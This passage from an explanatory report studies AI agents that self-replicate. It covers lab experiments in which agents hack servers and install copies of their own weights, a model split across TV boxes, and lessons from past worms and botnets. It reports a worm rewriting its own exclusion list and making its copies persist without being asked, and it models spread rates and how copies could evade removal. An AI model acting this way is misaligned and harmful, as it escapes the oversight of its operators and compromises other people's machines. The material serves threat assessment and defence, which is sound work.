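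| Suitable hardware | GPUs ready on every target | A shared GPU pool in the main runs |
| A reason to spread | The prompt ordered it | The researchers built the harness for it |
| Staying hidden | Not required, because nobody was looking | The researchers deliberately left out concealment, and nobody was looking |

Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism, described Palisade's test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases". He thought the study was valuable and probably the first of its kind, but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Other experts told Live Science that the agents had carried out familiar steps on deliberately vulnerable systems, on researchers' instructions. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". The experts in Live Science were more worried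 about criminals using such agents than about AI systems spreading by themselves.

Palisade agreed with much of this. It acknowledged in its paper that each target application held the login details for the whole server, which real applications rarely do, and that an attacker would normally need further steps. According to The Decoder, the researchers expected hardened defences to stop most real attempts immediately. They replied that the study's main contribution is to show what happens after the break-in, and that AI systems are getting better at breaking in anyway. They also expected defenders to use AI, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

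Guan and colleagues could better defend the realism of their test because they took the weaknesses in their test network from public lists of those that attackers commonly use. They argue that most real attacks exploit known flaws and careless settings, as their worm did. They think the remaining limitations apply to this prototype and not to AI worms in general.

The critics are right that success rates would be lower on a real network. Their criticism does less to weaken the finding that agents can now install a working model on a server they control, because planting a flaw in the server's web application doesn't make the installation easier. The objection about monitoring remains unanswered, since neither study included security staff, who at a real company might notice the break-in, the installation or the GPU's sudden activity.

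### Barriers that gave way

GPT-5 could not install a working model on a new server in August 2025, but GPT-5.4 managed it a third of the time in March 2026. That barrier depended on the agent's skill and is temporary. Model size was also a temporary barrier, since a model that fits on one GPU can now replicate, at least on a datacenter GPU with 80 GB of memory. Palisade's paper suggests that its two newest Qwen models would also fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, but the researchers did not run them on one.

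A model's training cutoff is also no longer much of an obstacle. The need for a GPU on every machine is temporary too, because it disappears if the population can share a few GPUs, even without smaller models or more powerful devices.

### Barriers neither study tested

Finding suitable targets is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, according to Palisade's paper. A target has to be reachable, have a weakness that the agent can exploit and, for a replicator like Palisade's, have enough GPU memory. If a copy made one attempt an hour for ten days and succeeded 19% of the time on suitable machines, it would replace itself on average as long as at least one in 46 of the machines it tried was suitable. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million datacenter GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory for their model. Nobody has measured how many of the servers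 holding those GPUs an agent could reach and take over.

Neither study tested hardened isolation as a defence for the targets, but the Toronto researchers relied on it to contain their worm. They placed every essential control outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. This proved necessary because the worm sometimes rewrote its own program, including its list of machines to leave alone. The outer controls held in every run. This barrier depends on certain conditions, and the team had people and software checking them throughout, which few owners of ordinary computers have.

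The largest gap is the removal rate d. Nobody removed copies in the main Toronto runs, so d was zero and R = b/d had no finite value. The spread figures give a rough estimate of b, about a quarter of a new copy per copy per day. At that rate, defenders would bring R below 1 if they removed copies within about four days on average. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion at ten days. If copies lasted ten days, R would be between 2 and 3. But the estimate of b comes from a network where every machine was vulnerable, and the ten-day figure comes from intrusions by people, who usually try to hide. The Toronto worm did not try to hide, so defenders monitoring the network might have found it much sooner.

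In two runs, the worm made itself harder to remove by setting a machine to restart its copy automatically, although nobody had asked it to. In another run, which the researchers left out of their results, they had accidentally included the network's administrator passwords in the worm's files, and it spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours they stopped every copy they knew of, but they missed one that still had the passwords. It shared them with its new copies, and the worm spread across the network a second time.

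## Running and copying models on cheap consumer devices

Palisade and the Toronto team ran their models on datacenter GPUs, so a replicator like theirs would have to keep finding more of them. In a study published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman examined whether televisions and kitchen appliances could do the same job. They ran a model on a group of linked TV boxes, tested whether a small model could set up inference on many kinds of hardware, and had a very large model spread a small one through a simplified network. None of these separate experiments combined all the parts.

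### One model on fifteen TV boxes

Researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which are small computers that plug into a television, for about $55 each and connected them to one local network. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B is about 13 GB, too big for any one box, so they divided it between all 15.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer uses the output of the layer before it. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), each box in the group held two layers. Each box ran its own layers and sent the result to the next box, until the last box produced a token. The process then started again for the next token. The group produced 0.39 tokens per second, or one token about every 2.6 seconds.

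Splitting a model this way lets it fit in memory but doesn't make it faster. Each box reads only a fifteenth of the bytes needed for a token, but the boxes take turns, so the total reading time is the same as if one box held everything. At 4 bits per weight, generating a token with this model requires reading about 2 GB, so at 0.39 tokens per second the group read about 0.8 GB per second. Even cheap memory is usually several times faster than that. The boxes' weak processors and the network between them probably caused most of the delay.

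A device that has finished its part of one text can start on another while it waits, which raises the group's total output. This doesn't help a single agent much, because an agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

### Setting up inference on many kinds of hardware

The researchers also tested whether Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, could get inference running on different machines. It succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. Tom's Hardware lists small Nvidia boards, Macs with Apple's own chips, Intel servers, a Google AI chip, an AMD datacenter GPU and a PC with a high-end graphics card. Most of these are far more powerful than a TV box. The experiment shows that a small model can adapt to different hardware, but not that it can do so while running on a weak device.

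The model's success rate rose when each instance left notes for the next one. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and later generations between 61% and 84%. The notes are short text files, so they add almost nothing to what a replicator has to copy. With notes, the birth rate b, which the simple formula R = b/d treats as fixed, could rise as a population spreads. An increase in the success rate from 45% to 84% would nearly double b.

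However, the small model did no better when it could ask a stronger model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for advice, because it didn't know what to ask, according to Infobae. Guan and colleagues had argued that small models mainly lack information. This result suggests they also fail to recognise what information they need, which is harder for a harness to fix.

### The simplified replication chain

The researchers tested the full sequence on eight emulated Android devices, which were ordinary cloud servers running software that imitates an Android device. They placed an agent on the network and let it spread. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing the work. Zhou and Freeman write that models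 stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete it. Those must be closed models, whose weights a replicator could not simply download.

Several features made the test easier than real spread would be:

- Every device had an open maintenance port that required no password. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes the researchers as calling the result an upper bound on real-world success for this reason.
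- The devices were emulations on cloud servers, so they had a datacenter's connections and no owner who might unplug them.
- GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, because the emulated devices could not hold it.
- The model it installed was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is far smaller. No model with 30 billion weights or fewer completed the chain, so the installed models could not have carried on alone.
- The researchers did not test real security controls.

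Assuming an open port is realistic for some devices, since some cheap boxes ship with it open. On standard Android, according to Centrum.cz, the owner has to turn the port on in the developer settings and, on newer versions, also confirm a connection. How much the simplification matters therefore depends on what share of the boxes on the internet have the port open.

The separate server is a more basic limitation. Switching it off would have stopped the spread, even though every device had a working language model. The test therefore showed that a large model can direct the copying of a small one, but it did not show a weight-carrying replicator. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not demonstrated autonomous spread across real household devices. Nobody else has publicly shown a small model doing this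 either.

The study's list of replication steps, as Centrum.cz reports it, does not include staying on the machine. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the birth rate b but not about the removal rate d.

### How slow the spread would be

The researchers used the speed of the TV boxes and the token counts from their set-up experiments to estimate how long a model running on such boxes would need to set up inference on a new host. They estimated 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-weight Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma's range corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

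These times put a limit on b. The table assumes that a copy does nothing except set up new copies one at a time, that every attempt works, and that getting into the next machine takes no time.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set up a new copy | 28 to 51 hours | 71 to 150 hours |
| New copies per copy per day (b) | 0.47 to 0.86 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Doubling time if nobody removes copies | 0.8 to 1.5 days | 2.0 to 4.3 days |
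| How long a copy must last for R to reach 1 | 1.2 to 2.1 days | 3.0 to 6.3 days |

This matches the doubling time of "days" that Zhou and Freeman give. An ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes, according to Tom's Hardware, but here the model's reasoning slows the spread. Sending 13 GB over a 10 Mbit/s line takes about three hours, a small fraction of the set-up time. So on these devices, the common objection that models are too big to move matters less than how slowly the devices run them.

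The estimate for Gemma could be much too low. A copy of Gemma needs 15 boxes, and the table assumes that once the model has a working method for one box, ordinary software can repeat it on the other 14. If the model had to work out the set-up separately for each box, a new copy would take 44 to 94 days, and R would stay below 1 unless copies survived that long.

Tom's Hardware describes such a hybrid, in which conventional code does the routine work and the model handles only the unexpected. Set-up might then take minutes on a type of box that the population has dealt with before, and the table's value of b would be far too pessimistic. The replicator would also behave more like an ordinary worm on those boxes, and one set of patches could stop it from spreading through them until the model found another way in.

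Breaking into the next machine could take a replicator even longer than setting up the model. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens and 5% of attempts succeed, as in the earlier example, a successful break-in takes a million tokens on average, or about 30 days at 0.39 tokens per second. With the set-up time added, a copy of Gemma would have to keep running for about five weeks to replace itself. The researchers left the port open, which removed what might otherwise be the longest part of the cycle.

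### Why shutting it down would be hard

A self-replicating model that carries its own weights and runs on household devices has no company that can refuse to serve it and no main server to seize, so defenders would have to clean the devices themselves. Most owners of an infected TV box would not know it was infected. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the researchers describe one possible form of AI replication as a "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured computers. They also mention a model that quickly breaks into datacenters and one that tricks people into paying for its computing power.

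Because the birth rate is low, defenders can bring R below 1 without removing copies quickly. The study proposes that internet providers cut off infected customers until they clean their devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that this method cleared 92% of infections by Mirai, a 2016 botnet (a set of hijacked machines under common control), within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If removal happened at a steady rate, these figures imply average infection lifetimes of about 5.5 and 10.4 days.

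With a lifetime of 5.5 days, the times in the table give an R of 0.9 to 1.9 for Gemma and 2.6 to 4.7 for Qwen3.5-9B. Provider quarantine might therefore just about stop a replicator that needs three to six days per copy, but probably not one that needs only one or two. Quarantine also works only at the providers that use it, and cleaned machines that still have the same weakness can be reinfected.

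Even a large population of copies would have little computing power. The researchers considered a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. With each copy of Gemma split across 15 devices, the botnet could hold about 133,000 copies, and their combined output would equal that of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 datacenter GPUs.

Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time, even at 28 hours each, but a growing population of copies would share that work. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, which would take five to eleven weeks at Gemma's doubling times if nobody removed any copies and vulnerable devices remained easy to find. The objection is stronger as a point about usefulness, because the infected devices together would provide less computing power than a small company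 can rent.

### From one GPU to many weak devices

A year earlier, hardware still looked like a clear obstacle. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) described prototype malware that ran its own language model without an outside server. The malware's developer thought the technique was limited for the time being to high-end workstations and a new class of PCs with AI chips.

The TV boxes show that a model with 26 billion weights can run without a GPU, or even a single machine that can hold it. It needs a group of weak devices that have enough combined memory and can stay in contact. Not every model is portable this way, though. GLM-5.2 has about 29 times as many weights as Gemma, so at 4 bits per weight and with the same amount of data on each box, it would need about 430 boxes.

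La Nouvelle Tribune reports that, according to the researchers, the smallest model that can complete the replication chain is still too large for the devices to hold. Splitting a model lets the devices hold a larger one, and better small models reduce the size needed. The researchers project that small models will be able to complete the chain by the end of 2026.

Cheap boxes are also close to the worst hardware a replicator could use. According to the earlier calculation, a desktop computer with enough memory could run the same Gemma model at up to 45 tokens per second and do in roughly one hour what takes the boxes three to six days. But these desktops usually have better security than an off-brand TV box, so a replicator would have to choose between machines that are easy to enter and machines that run the model well. The hardware barrier is temporary, because a box with ten times the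 memory could hold the whole model, and a box ten times as fast would cut Gemma's set-up time to between 7 and 15 hours.

#### Devices that disappear

A model split across 15 boxes stops if any one of them fails, because every token has to pass through all the layers. If each box is on and reachable 95% of the time, and the boxes fail independently, all 15 are available together only 46% of the time. At 99% per box, they are available together 86% of the time. For GLM-5.2 on 430 boxes, even 99% per box would leave the whole group available only about 1% of the time.

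Removing copies from infected boxes has the same effect. If a box stays infected for 20 days on average, a group of 15 loses one about every 32 hours, less than half the shortest time Gemma would need to set up another copy.

Spare boxes would solve much of this problem. If each pair of layers had two boxes, each available 95% of the time, the group would work about 96% of the time, but each copy would need 30 boxes. Replacing a lost box means sending about 0.9 GB, which takes about 12 minutes at 10 Mbit/s. No replicator in the study's experiments maintained a group like this, but the difficulty lies in the software and in having enough boxes nearby.

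#### Slow home connections

The researchers had all 15 boxes on one local network, whereas an ordinary home has one or two. A real group would usually have to span several homes and send data over the internet repeatedly to produce each token. If each of the 15 handovers between boxes took an extra 100 milliseconds, the group would slow from 0.39 to about 0.25 tokens per second. Home routers also normally block connections that start outside the home, so the boxes might need another machine to connect them. Relying on that machine would bring back some of the central control that the design avoids, because defenders could shut it down.

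Tom's Hardware expects a split model to generate "tremendous network traffic" that would be easy to detect. That is plausible for distributing the weights, but running the model takes much less traffic. If each box passes on 3,000 16-bit numbers for every token, it sends about 6 kilobytes per token, or 200 megabytes per day at 0.39 tokens per second. Text that the model reads also has to pass through the boxes, but even ten times as much traffic would equal no more than an hour or so of high-definition video. An internet provider might still notice the pattern, because TV boxes in different homes rarely have reason to exchange data all day.

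#### Slow reasoning

At 0.39 tokens per second, a copy produces about 34,000 tokens per day. Reasoning its way out of a single mistake can take hours, during which the target may change its address, lose power or receive an update. Slow agents therefore benefit more than fast ones from notes and saved programs, which reduce how much they have to work out again. Adding devices to the pipeline wouldn't solve the problem, because every token would still have to pass through the layers one after another.

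### Reactions to the study

Security experts disagreed mostly about how urgent the results are. Geo News reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and rejected the idea that running a small model on cheap TVs amounted to a security crisis. The researchers' own figures support his view of the current risk. They also do little to support a warning a month earlier from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year, because that would require much more than a fleet of TV boxes.

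Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that a worm able to improvise ways into devices, and to run across many of them without a central service, might have no single place where anyone could shut it down. This is compatible with Martin's view, because Li was describing what a working replicator could do, while Martin was objecting to the idea that the experiments already amount to a crisis. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the scenario reasonable to consider after the AI incidents of the previous three months, but warned against treating it as a prediction because nobody knows how likely it is.

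Infobae points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the study presents open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, as what a replicator needs. This is a good reason to be careful with the company's framing and timeline, but a weaker reason to doubt the measurements, since anyone can buy similar devices and download Gemma, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 to repeat the experiments.

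In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published at the end of October, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat less novel than it seems. That is true of the devices, which criminals were already hijacking in large numbers without AI. A program that can work out how to use a device the program's makers never planned for would be new, and the test on nine hardware types is the study's best evidence of this ability.

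According to evidence published in November in *Google otkrio da je proizvođač Android TV uređaja namerno zarazio* (Božović, 2026), Google found that a certified manufacturer had shipped Android TV devices with a hidden back door for years, turning 1.3 million of them into a botnet. Anthropic had used uncertified boxes, so this finding shows that the weakness extends beyond the cheapest unbranded products. However, a hidden back door is less useful to a replicator than an open port, because the replicator would first have to find it and learn how to use it.

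## How past worms and botnets spread and what stopped them

Past worms and botnets offer the best evidence of how fast owners and security teams would remove copies of an AI agent. People have been finding, blocking and cleaning up self-spreading programs since 1988, and no laboratory experiment with AI agents has measured the speed of removal. The six outbreaks below stopped or shrank for different reasons.

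| Outbreak | Machines infected | Fix available beforehand | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 | No | Its own flaw made it conspicuous |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Six months | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
| Conficker, 2008 | Several million | Four weeks | Defenders cut off its operators, who gave it up |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | Rarely | Probably clean-up by a few network operators |
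| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 | Two months | A check in its own code |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | About 2 million | Rarely | Police seized its control servers |

The sizes of these worms and botnets are estimates. A home device can appear under several internet addresses in one week, which inflates some counts, and an entire office can share one address, which lowers others.

### Outbreaks that lasted minutes or days

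Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It reached an estimated tenth of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet. It could run on only two families of computer, which limited its spread, but a design mistake did more to end it. Each new copy checked whether the machine already had one. Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he made one copy in seven keep running anyway. The copies built up and slowed machines so much that administrators noticed within hours. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes in about a day, and most sites were clean within a few days.

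The Slammer worm spread too fast for people to intervene. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into one packet, the small unit in which data crosses the internet. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had already released a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their earlier report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put its doubling time at 8.5 seconds.

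Those figures fit the simple model of spread. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one address in 57,000 was vulnerable. Early on, the average copy tried 4,000 addresses per second, so it found a new victim about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds.

Slammer's traffic congested networks and delayed the last infections, but the worm still reached nearly every machine it could infect. After about three minutes, its copies were sending 55 million probes per second, many networks were saturated, and growth slowed. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, which was easy because it used a channel that few of them needed. Moore and colleagues concluded that this blocking relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the number of infected machines. They also warned that blocking a worm that used an everyday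 channel, such as ordinary web traffic, might do more harm than the worm.

### Outbreaks that a patch could have prevented

In October 2008, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that Conficker exploited. The worm appeared four weeks later and still infected millions of Windows computers. Its copies looked for instructions at a list of internet domain names that changed every day. In February 2009, a group of companies and internet bodies began registering those names before the operators could. The operators responded with a version that could choose from 50,000 names a day. The defenders still prevented the operators from reaching most of the copies, and the operators eventually abandoned the worm.

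This did not clean the machines. Six years later, nearly a million computers still had Conficker, though nobody controlled it. Even if the outbreak had peaked at ten million computers, falling to one million in six years means the number halved only about every 22 months.

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. It encrypted files on computers in about 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found an unregistered domain name in its code and registered it, hoping to track the infections. He did not know that the worm contacted that domain before doing anything else and stopped if it got an answer. Registering the domain halted most of the outbreak within hours.

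Six weeks later, many computers still had the same flaw, and another worm, NotPetya, exploited it. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate of over $10 billion in damage worldwide. NotPetya could also use login details it found on infected machines to spread within a company, even to patched computers.

### Devices that nobody maintains

Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders and home routers, mainly by trying factory-set passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses, where any incoming probe was likely to be unwanted. Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, initially doubling every 75 minutes, and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices.

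Mirai's author published its code in September 2016, and other criminals produced dozens of variants. In late November, a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers raised the number of infected devices to 600,000. Many Deutsche Telekom customers had these routers, and the company patched them soon afterwards. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 devices were still infected.

The decline was uneven. Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5% of its infections between September and February, and the Vietnamese operator VNPT lost 90%, while a few other networks gained infections. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that certain operators had acted, although they did not observe the clean-up directly. The infections were also concentrated in September, when ten networks held 44% of them and a hundred held 79%.

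Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device still had its old password, so another copy could soon find it and infect it again. Mirai spread so fast that it hardly needed to survive restarts to keep hundreds of thousands of devices infected for weeks.

Kimwolf, the botnet of mostly Android TV boxes whose computing power Zhou and Freeman estimated, is a recent descendant of this approach. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced its operators to August 2024, when they were infecting other household devices under the name Aisuru. They moved to TV boxes around August 2025. Cybersecurity News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Hijacked 1.8 Million Android Devices Worldwide* reported infections in 222 countries and regions. KrebsOnSecurity's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the security company Synthient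 could see more than two million infected devices, two-thirds of them TV boxes with no built-in security.

The Kimwolf botnet reached devices behind home routers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes it as infecting devices that a firewall normally separates from the rest of the internet. Kimwolf could also search a home's or company's local network for more devices, and KrebsOnSecurity reported that it was surprisingly common in corporate and government networks. It therefore looks unsafe to assume that a device behind a router is out of an AI replicator's reach.

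In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized domain names and servers used by Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man accused of running Kimwolf. The seizures and arrest depended on Kimwolf having central servers and operators.

### How fast owners fix known flaws

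The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Owners have the most reason to fix these flaws, so data on them give a favourable picture of patching. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion patching records, each for one flaw on one machine, that the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's yearly report on data breaches.

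In 2025, 35% of affected machines still had a flaw four weeks after CISA listed it, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of a fix under current practice, or some 47 million open flaws.

The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days, and organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year. But the number they had to close had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations fixed 63.7 million flaws before CISA listed them, 30% more than the year before, but the share of the total fixed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

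Verizon's own figures look worse. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The gap between 9 and 43 days is probably because the two figures count different things. Fixing a flaw on one computer is quicker than fixing it on every computer a company owns, and a worm needs only one unfixed computer to get in.

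Flaws in the devices that stand between a company's network and the internet are especially exposed. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in these devices, according to SecurityWeek's coverage of Verizon's 2025 report.

Qualys sells patch-management products, so it benefits from Abbasi's conclusion that people can't keep up without automation. The measurements are still probably too optimistic for the internet as a whole, because they come from organisations that scan their machines for flaws, which hardly any households do for their TV boxes.

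### What a takedown leaves behind

Sality, a Windows virus that criminals had run since 2003, is the closest historical parallel to a replicator without a central server. Infected machines passed instructions directly to one another, so there was no main server to seize. The virus attached itself to programs and travelled with them through shared folders and removable drives, so it kept infecting new machines without any effort from its operator. CyberScoop put the total at more than 11 million infected devices over 23 years.

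On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement agencies in several countries cut off the operator of the Sality botnet from the about 15,000 machines that were still infected. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) attributes the success to two weaknesses. Sality's copies accepted any machine that answered correctly as another copy, so the defenders could join the network and replace the copies' lists of contacts. The operator also had no practical way to fix this, because an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

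The operation did not remove Sality from the infected machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* explains that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet providers to find and notify the owners. This is slower than cutting off the operator, but only this step would matter against copies that need no instructions.

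Criminals also build spare control channels. Glassworm, a self-replicating program that targeted software developers, had four. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* notes that earlier reports had called it unkillable because one channel used a public blockchain, a shared record that nobody can edit. In May 2026, defenders disrupted all four channels at once, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026).

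Reliable figures on how often botnets return are hard to find, but there are many examples:

- Kelihos, a botnet of about 40,000 computers, lost its control network in September 2011. The Verge Today reports that a new variant then appeared with almost 140,000 infected addresses. Defenders disrupted that one too, and had to act against Kelihos again in 2017.
- Police took over the servers of Emotet in January 2021 and later sent infected machines an update that removed it. It was back by November.
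- Defenders moved against Kimwolf's control servers in December 2025. Unit 42 found a new variant on 3 February 2026 in which the developers had added a function specifically in response.
- Google (2026) disrupted IPIDEA, a network that routed strangers' traffic through household devices, in January 2026, and later acted against a similar network called NetNut.

In each case except the last, people kept control of the project and rebuilt it. Where the operator gave up, as with Conficker, the infection lingered but did not recover. Weak devices also remain available after any single botnet is shut down. In November 2026, eight months after the action against Kimwolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported the takedown of a botnet of 1.3 million TV boxes that had shipped with a back door.

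### Rules for manufacturers

Owners rarely maintain household devices, so governments have begun to make manufacturers responsible for their security. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have either a unique password or a step that makes the owner set one. A British law that took effect on 29 April 2024 bans universal default passwords, the weakness Mirai depended on. It also requires manufacturers to give a contact for reporting security problems and to state how long they will provide updates, but it sets no minimum period. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

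The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, products must have secure default settings, and manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years in most cases.

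The main requirements won't apply to devices that manufacturers put on the market before that date, unless someone substantially modifies them. If owners replaced a fifth of the remaining old devices each year, about half would still be in use three years later, at the end of 2030.

The rules are also least likely to reach the products that matter most here. The TV boxes that Kimwolf infected come from what KrebsOnSecurity calls a "dizzying range" of no-name brands, so a regulator may struggle to find anyone to fine. The British rule concerns passwords and does not obviously cover maintenance ports that need none, like those in Zhou and Freeman's test. Some devices are infected before they are sold, which Google found had helped to build Badbox 2.0, a botnet of over 10 million uncertified Android devices. Importers and shops also have duties under both laws, so a large online marketplace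 that stopped selling such boxes might achieve more than fines against their makers.

### Which of these limits would apply to an AI replicator

#### Speed

Slammer needed about 16 doublings to reach 75,000 machines, which takes a little over two minutes at 8.5 seconds each. On the TV boxes, at the rates Zhou and Freeman's figures imply, 16 doublings would take two to three and a half weeks for the 9-billion-weight model and one to two months for Gemma. These times assume that every attempt works and no copy is removed. Defenders analysed the Morris worm in a day and WannaCry in hours, so they would have plenty of time to analyse a worm this slow.

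However, those outbreaks made machines unusable, so people looked for the cause. Kimwolf's operators had about seven months between moving to TV boxes and losing their servers, and Sality's had 23 years. Slow spread gives defenders more time only if someone is looking for the infection.

AI self-propagation isn't necessarily slow on better hardware. Palisade's chain across four countries took about 54 minutes per machine, close to Mirai's early doubling time, though the targets were prepared in advance.

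#### Searching for targets

A model that has to reason about each target is too slow to search by trying random addresses, as Slammer did. At 35 attempts a day, the earlier estimate for a desktop computer, a copy would take four and a half years to find one of Slammer's victims. An AI replicator would therefore need ordinary software to do the searching and pass only promising targets to the model. Such software is common, and its probes are relatively easy for defenders to detect.

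#### Patching

Worms with fixed code exploit one weakness, or a few, and stop spreading when they run out of vulnerable machines. If 9% of machines never get the patch for a flaw, a worm that uses only that flaw cannot infect the other 91% once they are patched. Suppose an AI replicator can use any of ten flaws, each still open on 9% of machines. If the flaws are distributed independently, 61% of machines have at least one (1 − 0.91^10). In practice, the same neglected machines tend to miss many patches, so the share would lie between 9% and 61%.

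Partial patching could work much better against a slow AI replicator than it did against Slammer. Spread stops once the protected share of machines exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number of machines each copy infects when none are protected. A Slammer copy that ran for an hour could infect about 250 machines, so with 91% of them patched, each copy would still have infected more than 20. If R were 3, the same 91% would cut infections to about 0.3 per copy, and the spread would stop. But if 61% of machines were open to at least one of ten flaws the replicator could exploit, each copy would infect about 1.8 machines and it would keep spreading. The value of partial patching therefore depends on how many different weaknesses the replicator can actually use.

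Past botnets adapted because people changed them. Mirai's variants came to attack 11 further kinds of network service, and Kimwolf's developers responded to a takedown within about two months. An agent that could make such changes itself would combine Conficker's ability to run without an operator with Kimwolf's ability to adapt, which none of the historical cases did.

#### Flaws and hidden switches

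Copies of an AI replicator would share most of their code, so a mistake in the harness could stop all of them, as the domain check stopped WannaCry. Defenders could not count on this, because an agent that meets an error can try to repair it, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own program. For the same reason, a deliberate off switch would be less dependable than in fixed code.

The Morris worm was also noticed because it used too much of the machine, and this problem could be worse for an AI replicator. People whose TV boxes were infected with Kimwolf could go on watching television while the malware relayed traffic. A TV box that runs part of a language model all day may stutter, and a company that pays for GPUs is likely to notice when they are busy for no reason. Copies that use a model running on another machine avoid this problem.

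#### Takedowns and arrests

If a self-replicating AI runs on hosted models and can switch between providers, AI companies would have to act against it together, as defenders did against Glassworm's four channels. An arrest would help less than it did with Kimwolf, because the copies already have their goal.

A replicator that carries its own weights looks more like Sality. If weak devices share one model, they have to find and trust each other, and defenders may be able to join the group, as they joined Sality's. Cutting Sality's machines off from one another left the operator without a botnet, but any copy of the replicator that could run a model by itself would keep working.

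Mirai is more encouraging on this point, because a hundred networks held 79% of its infections. If those hundred operators had blocked every infected device at once, and copies chose targets in proportion to where the infections were, R would have fallen by 79%. That would stop any replicator with an R below about 4.7. The operators would need a reliable way to recognise infected devices, which was possible with Mirai because its probes carried an unusual pattern.

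Restarts would also set back slow replicators more. Mirai lost a device whenever its owner restarted it, but another copy soon reinfected it. A model that takes 28 to 150 hours to set up on TV boxes could not recover that quickly, so it would have to survive restarts or run on devices that stay on for days.

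## What the 2026 incidents and agent worms show about real defences

AI agents have copied themselves in undefended laboratory networks, but nobody has seen such agents spread in the wild. The closest evidence about real defences comes from the summer of 2026, when three organisations disclosed that AI agents they were testing had acted against real systems or people outside the tests. None of the agents replicated, but the cases show how quickly defenders noticed an AI intruder and what made it stop.

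### Three cases of agents acting outside their tests

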